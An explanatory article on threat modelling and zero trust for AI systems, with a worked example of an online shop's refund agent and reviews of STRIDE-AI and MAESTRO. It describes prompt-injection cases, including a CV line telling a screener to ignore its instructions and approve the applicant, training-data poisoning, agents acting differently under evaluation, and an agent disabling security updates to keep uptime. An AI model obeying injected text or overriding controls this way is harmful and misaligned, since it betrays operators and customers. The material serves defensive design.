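# Threat modelling AI systems from the start of a project, and applying zero trust to models and agents

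## What are threat modelling and zero trust, and what does AI change?

Threat modelling means using a system's design to work out what could go wrong and what to do about it. Zero trust is an approach to access in which a system checks each request individually and never grants one because of the network it came from. Software engineers developed threat modelling, much of it at Microsoft from about 1999. Network specialists came up with the idea of zero trust in the early 2000s, and it has had that name since 2010. Most of this work also applies to AI systems, but some of it depends on properties of ordinary software that AI systems lack.

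### Threat modelling

A common introduction to threat modelling is a set of four questions from Adam Shostack, who led the design of a Microsoft threat-modelling tool and now trains companies in the practice. The people building a system ask what they are working on, what can go wrong, what they are going to do about it and, afterwards, whether they did a good job. A threat model is the record of their answers, including how they check the result.

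The wording of the four questions took from 2006 to 2014 to settle, and most of it is deliberate, as Shostack explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). A team that asks what it is "building" tends to analyse the whole system, including finished parts, and reopen old decisions, while "working on" keeps attention on the part that is still easy to change. People who have never seen a threat catalogue can answer "What can go wrong?", and the phrasing avoids arguments over what counts as a threat. "What are we going to do about it?" allows a team to reduce a risk, eliminate it, transfer it or accept it. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company never uses again but must still guard, so the sensible answer is to stop collecting them.

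The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found any threats and filed them as bugs. It later also covered whether the work was effective and worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack wrote with fourteen other practitioners, replaces "good" with "good enough". Shostack accepts that this helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long run.

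In threat modelling, an asset is anything worth protecting, such as customer records, training data or the power to make a payment. A data-flow diagram shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the data that passes between them. A trust boundary is a place in the design where data or requests pass between parts that different people control, or that the designers trust to different degrees.

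*Threat Modeling*, a November 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, applies these terms to an invented company called Fabrikam, which wants to collect accounting files from its sales force, analyse them on a server and produce weekly reports. The first diagram mistakenly shows data entering the analysis database but nobody reading it. For security purposes, whoever reads the data is part of the system, even though the customer had not mentioned any readers and a designer might call them out of scope. The corrected diagram also treats everything on the salespeople's side as outside parties, because an attacker who controls a laptop need not run Fabrikam's software or follow its protocol. The trust boundary therefore runs between the laptops and the server.

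The team then checks each element of the diagram against STRIDE, a list of six threat categories. Each category is the violation of a property the system should have, and the Fabrikam system provides an ordinary example of each one.

| Category | Property it violates | Example in the sales system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Another company's server poses as Fabrikam's and collects the salespeople's files |
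| Tampering | Integrity | A salesperson overwrites a file on the server to hide a suspicious sale |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A salesperson submits revised figures over the old ones and denies having done it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper reads the accounts as they cross the internet |
| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker blocks the collection server on the last day of a quarter |
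| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An attacker sends input that makes the collection process run the attacker's own code |

Not every category applies to every element. A process is open to all six. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties are open to spoofing and repudiation. Much of the method's appeal is that it makes the search finite, so nobody has to imagine every possible attacker. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it cannot prove a system secure. Parts that are safe alone may be unsafe together, and threats often appear only when someone joins systems whose designers made different assumptions. Joining systems is a large part of what people now use AI agents for, so this limitation probably matters more now than it did in 2006.

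### Zero trust

Companies used to defend their networks mainly with a perimeter, putting firewalls at the edge and letting anyone inside move fairly freely. In *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester, Kindervag (2010) recalled an industry saying that a network should be like an M&M, crunchy outside and soft in the middle. His main example against this approach was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a firm that supplied software to American credit bureaus. Cummings had the bureaus' client passwords, and a criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed let his partners keep downloading reports until 2002. A customer, Ford's credit company, discovered the theft, which neither his employer nor the bureaus had noticed. The US government estimated that about 30,000 identities were stolen and that the direct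 loss was at least $2.7 million.

A stronger firewall would have done little about this, since the passwords were genuine. Kindervag proposed that security staff stop distinguishing between a trusted internal network and an untrusted external one. He wanted them to secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, inspect and log all traffic, and give each person or program only the access its task needs, which is called least privilege.

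Google reached a similar design after Operation Aurora, a 2009 attack that, according to BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, prompted the company to rethink how staff reach internal applications. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, announced that Google was removing its privileged intranet and moving corporate applications onto the internet. Two years later Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, described how the system worked. Every resource has a minimum trust tier, a central service continually reassesses every device's tier, and gateways check the device's tier against the resource's minimum. A laptop that lacks some minor patches loses access to certain applications. One that lacks a critical patch may reach only the services that repair it, and a stolen one can lose all access. However, the system relied on an inventory that drew on more than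 15 data sources, and a typing error in a device's record could lock an employee out.

Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, wrote the standard description of the approach for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it as Special Publication 800-207. They trace the idea back past Kindervag to US defence work and to the Jericho Forum, a group that in 2004 publicised the case against relying on network location. Their seven tenets, in plain words:

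1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. All communication gets the same protection wherever it travels. A request from the office network meets the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. The decision depends on current circumstances: who is asking, from which device and in what condition, at what time, and whether the behaviour looks normal.
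5. The organisation monitors the security condition of every device and program connected with it, and takes none of them on faith.
6. Checks on identity and permission come before access and recur during the session.
7. The organisation gathers what it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses that to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal and expect most organisations to mix zero trust with perimeter defence. They also exclude anonymous public services, because a company cannot impose its internal policies on customers. The tenets therefore only partly cover an AI assistant that is open to the public.

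In zero trust, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point between the requester and the resource carries out the decision. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where a checkpoint screens passengers and everyone past it is trusted to move about the terminal. In effect, they advise moving the checkpoint close to the resource, so that the trusted area is as small as possible.

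For example, when an employee tries to open the human-resources database from a company laptop, a program on the laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. These two components make up the decision point. The engine checks the request against the employee's privileges, the laptop's software and patch level, and the database's own requirements, which might include a second login factor or a ban on connections from abroad. It also uses reports of current attacks. Then it grants or refuses access and logs the decision.

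If the answer is yes, the administrator sends connection details, such as a session key, to the program on the laptop and to a gateway directly in front of the database, which together form the enforcement point. Encrypted data flows between them, and the database communicates only with the gateway. The administrator closes the channel when the employee finishes, the session times out, or the employee fails a repeat check. These commands travel on a separate channel, the control plane, while the employee's data travels on the data plane. Text in a personnel record ordinarily has no way to change the access policy, a protection that language models lack.

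### The parts of an AI system

Most current AI systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it, called a token. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's output fits a set of examples, called the training data. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

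The model receives a prompt, which is all the text the surrounding software gives it, including the developer's instructions and the user's message. In retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Memory is text saved from earlier work that the software can add to later prompts. Tools are functions outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. The model cannot run them itself, so it outputs a request, known as a tool call, and ordinary software executes it. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools with limited human direction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance of May 2026 that Australia's cyber agency, ASD's ACSC, wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, lists much the same components and warns that each one gives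 attackers another way in.

Much of this fits easily on a data-flow diagram. Weights, document collections and memory are data stores, and training is a process that data flows into. Shostack made this point about Microsoft's early guidance on machine learning in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020). Microsoft had told teams to change how they viewed trust boundaries and to ask whether they trained on user-supplied inputs. Shostack was puzzled that this counted as a change, because to him it meant drawing the training data on the diagram and tracking the boundaries it crosses.

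### What AI changes

An engineer can read the code of Fabrikam's collection process to find out what it does with a malformed file. A model's behaviour comes from training, so reading the code that runs it reveals very little about how it will respond to a given input. Reviewers have to test it instead, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that models may show abilities nobody programmed and that agents may behave differently while being evaluated, which makes testing a weaker substitute for reading the code. In their example, which involves no error in the code, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because updates cause reboots.

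A diagram still helps to some extent when the threat involves learned behaviour. Microsoft's guidance described an attack that adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model's reading changes from normal to abnormal, and stated that the attacker needs no special privileges. After sketching the system, Shostack objected that an attacker would need permission to write the altered image back into the clinical store, a precondition that the description had missed and the diagram exposed. But he conceded that he would not expect analysts using STRIDE to discover the attack without special training.

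The second change is that instructions and data reach the model in the same text. Telephone networks once had a similar fault. Commands to the switch travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone. A redesign that became standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, attributes many computer vulnerabilities to the same mixing of data and commands. One example is SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in what should be ordinary input. Schneier considers prompt injection a similar technique.

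Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't have to be the user. The Record reported an example from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. The text can also arrive through a web search, an email or a retrieved document.

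Developers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's entry separately. LLMs offer no equivalent. According to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and the danger arises when developers combine the two and then treat the response as if a boundary existed. A threat modeller can draw a boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's email, but the model will not enforce it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be. The NCSC would rather have developers treat the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that can be tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority.

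An agent also chooses its own sequence of actions. Fabrikam's server collects, analyses and reports in that order because a programmer wrote it that way. An agent's designer decides which tools it can reach, but the model chooses which of them to use and in what order. Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be harmless, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the file. The agencies warn about unforeseen sequences like this, and about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up and keep relying on the result.

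They also describe an update agent with broad write access to company machines. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, because its own permissions allow both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes the adjustment as a move from access control to action control: besides rules about which data a program may read, there must be rules, applied when it acts, about which tools it may use and what it may do with them.

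### How the two practices fit together

Hernan and colleagues report a disagreement over Fabrikam that shows where threat modelling and zero trust meet. One data flow, from the analysis process to its database, lies entirely inside the trust boundary. A strict theorist would ignore it because the designers trust everything inside that boundary. A practitioner would answer that anything can fail, and zero trust makes that answer the general rule. Hernan and colleagues side with neither. They recommend spending more effort on the exposed flows without assuming that the inner one is safe, since the database may turn out to be on another machine.

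Threat modelling identifies where a design assumes trust, and zero trust replaces those assumptions with checks. Threat modelling comes first because a team that has not worked out its assets and data flows cannot tell where an enforcement point belongs or how little privilege a task needs. Rose and colleagues likewise put identifying users, assets and risky processes before writing any policy. With an LLM, the exercise will usually turn up one assumption that no check inside the model can replace, which is that the model will treat a retrieved document as data rather than as instructions. The nearest place for a dependable check is outside the model, just before software executes a tool call. An ordinary access check there tests identity and permission, and an agent following an attacker's instructions may well pass both tests.

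## How is an AI system threat-modelled before anything is built?

When designing the system, a team decides where to put that check and how much an agent can do after passing it. Both decisions are easy to change before anything is built. The threat-modelling procedure has eight steps.

| Step | Who attends | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose and ask whether it needs an agent | Product owner, someone who does the work today, lead engineer | One page on the problem, including the alternatives the team rejected |
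| 2. List assets and unacceptable outcomes | The same people, the data custodian and someone from finance | A list of assets and a few outcomes the business will not accept |
| 3. Sketch two or three designs | Engineers | A data-flow diagram for each design |
| 4. Mark trust boundaries | Engineers and a security specialist | The same diagrams with the boundaries drawn in |
| 5. List threats | Everyone from the earlier steps | An unranked list that ties each threat to a data flow |
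| 6. Rank the threats | Product owner, finance, data custodian, security specialist | Scores, with the guesses behind them |
| 7. Turn each threat into a requirement | Engineers and the future owners of the requirements | A requirement, an owner and a test, or a signed decision to accept the risk |
| 8. Record assumptions | Whoever keeps the threat model | A list of assumptions, each with the event that would break it |

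In a small firm, one person may fill several of these roles. The data custodian, who controls access to the data and is responsible for its integrity, is easy to leave out. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires a custodian who works for the developer to take part when the team decides what the system is for and what data it needs.

### Purpose, assets and candidate designs

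In this invented example, an online shop plans a support agent that reads customers' tickets, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends email. The shop receives 300 refund requests a week. Of these, 240 are for £50 or less, and those average £20. Customers wait two days for an answer, and the shop wants to settle simple cases within an hour.

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Work involving customer records and refunds arguably fails that test. An order-tracking page could show customers where their parcel is without any model, and a returns form with fixed rules could handle unopened goods. Neither can interpret a rambling message about a cracked lid and a missing spoon, so the shop has a reasonable case for using a language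 model to read tickets. The case for letting the model pay refunds is much weaker, and the one-page statement should record that doubt.

The assets are customers' names, addresses and order histories, the money available for refunds, the power to send email from the shop's domain, the credentials that give access to all of these, and the log of what happened. The team then writes down the outcomes it will not accept, in terms specific enough that someone could check whether they had occurred:

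- One customer sees another customer's order or address.
- More than £1,000 leaves the shop in mistaken automatic refunds in a single day.
- A stranger gets the shop to email people who never wrote to it.
- Nobody can establish why the shop paid a refund.

The engineers sketch three designs, because a single design tends to become the plan before anyone questions it. In the single-agent design, one model reads the ticket and has tools for orders, refunds and email. In the drafting design, the model suggests a reply and a refund, and a member of staff approves both. In the split design, a model reads the ticket but has no tools, and ordinary software decides whether to pay the refund.

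The single-agent design has the most data flows to examine:

1. A customer sends a ticket, sometimes with a photograph, over the internet to the shop's ticket system.
2. The agent's software combines the ticket with the developer's instructions and sends the resulting prompt to the model supplier.
3. The model requests an order lookup. The order database returns the record, and the software adds it to the next prompt.
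4. The model requests a refund, which the software sends to the payment provider with the shop's credentials.
5. The model chooses an email's recipient and text, and the mail service sends it.
6. The software writes each event to a log.

Four easily drawn trust boundaries separate the shop from its customers, the model supplier, the payment provider and the people who receive its email. A fifth, inside the prompt, separates the developer's instructions from the ticket. The engineers draw it as a dashed line because the model does not enforce it.

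Most teams would probably miss a sixth. The order record includes a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout, so when the agent looks up an order, a stranger's text enters the prompt through the shop's own database. For an AI system, it helps to ask who wrote the text in every data flow, as well as which machine it came from.

### Threats and their ranking

The whole group now follows each data flow and asks what could go wrong, using STRIDE as a prompt and a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems to fill gaps. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a worked example for a small image classifier, recommends holding informal whiteboard sessions with the engineers and listing at least one threat in each STRIDE category for every asset. Its author finds that people often forget repudiation, such as how to prove who replaced the model file. He also ran Microsoft's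 threat-modelling tool, which generated 96 threats for this small system. Many were repetitive, and he notes that engineers often complain about the noise, but the tool also found problems he might have missed.

The list should include failures that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes threat modelling as a way to prepare a team for real-world failures as well as deliberate attacks.

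For the ranking, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they give no scale. The shop makes its own, from 1 to 3 on each measure, and multiplies the three numbers:

- Likelihood is 1 if the team expects the event less than once a year, 2 for a few times a year and 3 for every month.
- Impact is 1 for a loss under £500 with no personal data exposed, 2 for £500 to £10,000 or one customer's data, and 3 for anything larger.
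- Reversibility is 1 if staff can undo the damage within a day, 2 if they can undo part of it and 3 if they cannot undo it.

| Threat to the single-agent design | STRIDE category | Likelihood | Impact | Reversibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a ticket makes the agent look up other customers' orders and email them to the attacker | Information disclosure | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Someone quotes another customer's order number and receives that customer's details | Spoofing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
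| Text in a ticket makes the agent pay a refund that the shop does not owe | Elevation of privilege | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Text in a ticket makes the agent send fraudulent email from the shop's address | Spoofing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| A delivery note in an order record carries instructions that make the agent leak other orders | Tampering | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| An attacker breaks into a third-party add-on and uses the agent's access to accounts and refunds | Elevation of privilege | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
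| Customers' tickets enter model training, and the model later reproduces addresses from them | Information disclosure | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The log does not show which ticket or rule led to a disputed refund | Repudiation | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| The payment provider responds slowly, so the agent tries again and pays twice | None (no attacker) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Someone sends thousands of long tickets and uses up the budget for the model | Denial of service | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

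The add-on threat follows a scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners. An organisation gives a ticket-handling agent broad access at start-up and connects a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker who compromises the component can call sensitive account functions, because the agent relies on stored permission decisions. From there the attacker reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

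These scores are guesses, and the difference between a 12 and a 9 means very little. If the team raises the likelihood of the malicious delivery note from 1 to 2, its score doubles to 18 and it joins the top of the table. The shop therefore adds a rule that any threat with a 3 for both impact and reversibility gets a requirement, whatever its total, so that the team doesn't dismiss a potential disaster because it guessed a low likelihood. I expect the scores to be most useful for showing where people disagree, since finance and engineering may find they had different losses in mind.

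### Requirements and the changed design

Each threat then becomes a requirement with a named owner and a test that somebody can run.

| Requirement | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model that reads tickets has no tools. It fills in a form with two fields: a reason from a list of eight, and whether the customer wants a refund | Lead engineer | Give it 200 tickets with hidden instructions and confirm that the software accepts only valid forms |
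| Customers log in and pick the order and item from their own list. The software ignores order numbers in the message | Web team lead | Log in as one customer, quote another's order number and confirm that the reply reveals nothing about it |
| Ordinary code decides refunds. It pays once per item, never more than the price, to the original card, and automatically only up to £50 per order and £1,000 a day | Head of finance | Request £50.01, request the same item twice, and exceed the daily limit. Each attempt must stop and wait for staff |
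| The software sends fixed templates, and only to the address on the customer's account | Support manager | Put a different address in a ticket and confirm that no email reaches it |
| Only the refund code can use the payment credentials, and it checks permission at every request | Security specialist | Call the refund function from an add-on's account and confirm that it refuses |
| No ticket text enters model training | Data custodian | Check the supplier's contract, and try to open the ticket archive from a training account |
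| The log links every refund to its ticket, form and rule, and neither the model nor any add-on can alter it | Finance auditor | Pick ten refunds at random and reconstruct the reason for each |

Together, these requirements turn the single agent into the split design. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a similar separation of duties, with distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The malicious delivery note needs no requirement of its own because the model no longer sees order records. The once-per-item rule covers double payment. The shop accepts the risk of a flood of long tickets because staff could answer by hand for a day, and the support manager signs off on that decision.

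An attacker can still mislead the model into reporting a broken lid when nothing broke, but a customer could make the same false claim on an ordinary returns form, a risk the shop already accepts. The attacker would need ten qualifying orders to cost the shop £500, so the impact of a fraudulent refund drops from 2 to 1 and its score from 12 to 6. Even a persuasive ticket can't change the limits, because the code that applies them never reads the ticket.

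This design automates less, so staff must handle the 60 weekly requests above £50 and any question that the templates do not answer. The drafting design would send them all 300 requests, and someone who approves 300 mostly routine refunds a week will probably stop reading them carefully. This matters because, under the UK government's code, a team that counts human oversight as a control must also build and verify the technical measures that make it work.

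The result is barely an agent by the usual definition, since the model chooses almost nothing. The doubt the team recorded at the start was justified, because the shop needed a model only for reading, not for paying. Microsoft says that two organisations can start with the same model and tools and end up with very different security, depending on how each constrains what the agent may do.

### Early choices that are costly to reverse

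The team should spend most of its time on four choices that are much harder to undo than an email template, which the shop can change in an afternoon.

One is what data goes into training. If the shop trained a model on old tickets, it could not later delete one customer's address from the weights as it would delete a row from a database. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without that ticket. Keeping the tickets in a searchable collection instead avoids this, because deleting a document there removes it from future prompts. Attackers may also have planted material in public data. The UK government's code warns that developers are likely to discover such poisoning only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it, and recommends recording at least the source, such as a page's address, and the date.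 This is a basic form of provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from. A team that does not keep this record at the time may be unable to reconstruct it later.

The choice of model supplier also becomes harder to change as the project goes on. Engineers adjust their instructions and tests to the way one model behaves, and the supplier starts receiving customers' messages under whatever terms the shop signed. The code requires a due diligence assessment of outside providers, and it encourages developers to offer preview access and versioned interfaces so that buyers can examine a new model before switching to it. A buyer has the most leverage to ask for these before signing. The shop's two-field form also makes switching easier, because any model that can fill it in could replace the current one.

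The shop may find it hard to reduce the agent's autonomy later, even though an engineer can lower the £50 limit to zero in a minute. If the shop has moved its support staff to other work and customers now expect refunds within the hour, nobody is available to approve 300 requests a week. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise increasing access and autonomy in phases, so the shop might begin with staff approving every refund and raise the limit as evidence accumulates.

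Another early decision is whose credentials the agent will use. With one shared account, every request reaches the order database from the same powerful user, whichever customer's ticket prompted it. Permissions are far easier to narrow before anyone has built a tool that depends on access to every order. Narrowing them later means changing each tool, its access rules and its logging, and the old log entries still won't show on whose behalf the agent acted. The code requires teams to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions.

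### When to revise the model

Under the UK government's code, developers and operators must repeat the exercise when a new or updated setting creates security risks, at any stage of the system's life. A team can't hold a meeting over every setting, so it helps to name the changes that always count:

- A new tool. If the shop lets the software issue discount vouchers, it has created a second way to pay out money that the daily refund limit does not cover.
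- A new data source. If the model starts to read customers' photographs, an attacker can put instructions in a picture.
- A new model version. The refund limits still hold, but the model may sort complaints differently, so the shop reruns its 200 hostile tickets and a sample of ordinary ones. The code recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing it again.
- More autonomy. Raising the automatic limit from £50 to £200 means that ten fraudulent refunds could cost £2,000, which moves the impact score back to 2.

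A threat model can also become outdated when knowledge of attacks improves, even if the system stays the same. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a list of ways in which agents fail. The list was largely forward-looking and was based on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) explains that the team revised it after a year of attacking real systems. A threat model that borrowed from the 2025 list therefore needs another review, so a fixed review date is worth having alongside the list of changes.

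Recorded assumptions make it less likely that someone will change the system without noticing that the threat model depends on it. Embrace The Red's classifier shows how this could happen. Its threat model considers an attacker who uploads many wrongly labelled images to corrupt the training data, and marks the threat "N/A" because the system does not learn from what users upload. That was correct, but the entry gives nobody a reason to return to it if a later version does start learning from uploads. The shop's equivalent entry says what should happen:

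- **Assumption:** No ticket text enters model training.
- **What depends on it:** The team gave leaks through training a likelihood of 1 and did not consider customers poisoning the training data.
- **Owner:** The data custodian.
- **Control:** Training accounts have no permission to read the ticket archive.
- **Trigger:** Anyone asks for that permission, or the supplier changes its terms on customer data.
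- **Action:** The team rescores both threats before the custodian decides.

Six months later an analyst wants to train the model on past tickets so that it picks the right reason more often. The training job fails because it cannot open the archive, and the analyst's request for access goes to the custodian, who finds the entry. The team raises the likelihood of a leak from 1 to 2, which takes its score from 9 to 18. It also adds the threat that someone could file dozens of false complaints to teach the model that worn-out goods "arrived broken". The team might still approve the project if it uses only tickets that staff have checked and stripped of addresses. The assumption triggered this review because the shop had tied it to a permission that somebody would have to request, instead of relying on the analyst to read a note in a document.

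Some assumptions lack such a convenient barrier. For example, if the shop assumes that its supplier will announce model changes, an unannounced change will set off no alarm. The best substitute is probably to run the hostile tickets every week and look for differences in the results.

### What official guidance asks for at the design stage

The UK government's code has the most direct instructions for a team that has not started building. When deciding whether to create an AI system, the team must document the business need, the security risks and how it would deal with them. It must assess outside components for AI-specific risks and manage the risk from abilities the system does not need, such as accepting images when the task involves only text. If developers find a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell the organisation that will run the system, so that it can include the threat in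 its own threat model. The code is voluntary, so "must" here means required in order to follow it. The code itself uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

The code requires teams to analyse threats but does not prescribe a method or a way of ranking them. It recommends that teams cover AI-specific attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". The last two are ways of learning about the training data from a model's behaviour. Prompt injection, which is behind most of the shop's worst threats, appears in the code's introduction but not among these examples, so a team that treated them as a checklist would miss it.

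The UK government planned from the outset to submit the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a wider standard. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the British provisions on the initial assessment, permissions, threat analysis and major updates almost word for word. Both documents define threat modelling as part of design and development, but they also require teams to repeat it for new settings at any stage, which is the safer instruction to follow.

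Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding law, but it applies only to systems the act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which predates this year's amendments, requires developers to design these systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their defences must cover poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not mention threat modelling, but it requires security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, and it is hard to see how a team could show that without some record of the risks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions, so compliance may be hard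 to judge even for a careful team.

The European Union postponed Article 15 in July 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product safety law. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses. The shop's refund software resembles none of these. If the shop later used it to decide who may pay in instalments, that could count as credit assessment, so the threat model should list that change as a reason to get legal advice.

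The joint guidance of May 2026 is less clear about timing. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell designers to understand the threats and build in mitigations before development begins, and an appendix lists threat modelling among the prerequisites for development. But their main advice on threat modelling is in the chapter on deployment, perhaps because that chapter is mainly for vendors and operators, many of whom will be adding a finished agent to an existing system. An organisation that builds its own agent should follow the advice to designers, because by deployment it will already have chosen its supplier, its training data and the agent's credentials.

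## How do the main methods and threat catalogues differ?

The shop's team used STRIDE to search its design for threats and a catalogue of known attacks to fill the gaps. STRIDE is a method, which is a procedure for finding what could go wrong in a particular system. A catalogue lists threats that people have already found, usually in other systems. Without a catalogue, a team using a method will find little beyond what its members already know to look for. If it has only a catalogue, it has a long list and can't tell which entries matter to its own data flows.

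Threat modelling methods for AI systems differ mainly in where the search for threats starts, and a threat that is obvious from one starting point can be very hard to spot from another.

### STRIDE-AI

Hernan and colleagues applied STRIDE to the elements of a data-flow diagram. In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), Mauri and Damiani proposed starting instead from the assets that a machine-learning project produces at each stage, from gathering data through training and tuning to deployment and maintenance. They sort these assets into six groups: data, models, people, processes, tools and other artefacts. The data group includes raw data, labelled examples, the validation set that developers use to decide when to stop training, and the model's outputs.

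For each asset, the analyst lists how it could fail, identifies the security properties each failure would violate, and matches those properties to STRIDE categories. The analyst and the developers then work out what an attacker would need to carry out each threat. Since 2022 the method has also included a preparatory step borrowed from manufacturing, failure mode and effects analysis, in which the asset's owners state what it is supposed to do before anyone considers how it might fail.

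Mauri and Damiani also redefine the six properties to suit models. Availability means the model gives useful answers, clearly different from random noise, so a poisoned model that promptly returns nonsense has suffered denial of service. Their definition of confidentiality is stricter than the usual one. Suppose developers train a model *F* on a set of examples that includes a record *e*, then train a second model, *F′*, on the same set with a random record in place of *e*. *F* is confidential if observing it in use reveals no more about *e* than observing *F′* does. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which answers by finding the most similar stored example, fails this test completely because its training set is part of the deployed model.

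Their worked example comes from a European renewable energy company that predicts equipment failures. Sensors at power stations send readings to a logging device, which signs them. The company's own platform adds labels and streams the labelled data to an outside platform, where the model trains. The training data stream goes through the method like this:

1. **Failure.** Labelled data fails if someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels.
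2. **Properties.** The stream needs integrity and authenticity.
3. **Threats.** The matching STRIDE categories are tampering and spoofing.
4. **Conditions.** For spoofing, an attacker poses as one platform to the other. For tampering, an attacker either injects false readings or flips the labels on genuine ones.
5. **Score.** On DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 1 to 10, spoofing averages 4.0 and tampering 4.4. Both count as medium risks.

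The fourth step provides most of the value. The analyst can cross out injected readings because the logging devices sign the genuine ones. But the signatures don't prevent label flipping, because the company adds the labels after the devices sign the readings. A team that wrote "data is signed" next to "tampering" and stopped there would miss the label-flipping threat. The scores are as rough as the shop's, and Mauri and Damiani concede that DREAD ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent.

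The ready-made table that links assets to threats also has gaps. It lists only spoofing and tampering for labelled data, but the same row describes attackers adding random samples until any model trained on the data is useless, and classes this as an attack on availability. An analyst who copied the categories without reading the examples would miss denial of service. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that the method also gives little guidance on choosing defences.

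STRIDE-AI has a bigger problem with agents. It works well when the danger is that an asset becomes corrupt or leaks. But when an agent leaks a file through a sequence of permitted actions, every asset may be intact, and the sequence itself is not an asset produced at any stage of the life cycle.

### Working through components and layers

In 2020, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, examined the design of each part of a generic machine-learning system, from the raw data to the model's outputs. According to Mauri and Damiani, the institute identified 78 risks in this architectural risk analysis and selected a top ten. It has since applied the approach to large language models.

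This work is partly a method and partly a catalogue. The institute has already identified the risks in a generic system, so a team matches the generic parts to its own diagram, strikes out risks that do not apply and investigates the rest. The catalogue is particularly useful for reminding engineers of weaknesses that need no attacker, such as a model that has memorised its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. However, it does not account for details such as a business's customers or refund budget, so it cannot show which of the 78 risks would hurt a particular business. The top ten has the same limitation, so a team should not treat it as its own ranking.

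MAESTRO is a threat modelling method for AI agents, published in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides a system into seven layers: the underlying model, data operations, the agent framework, the deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem in which agents interact with users and one another. The team assigns the system's components to these layers, lists the threats in each layer, and then looks for threats that cross between layers. Finally, the team ranks the threats and plans how to deal with them.

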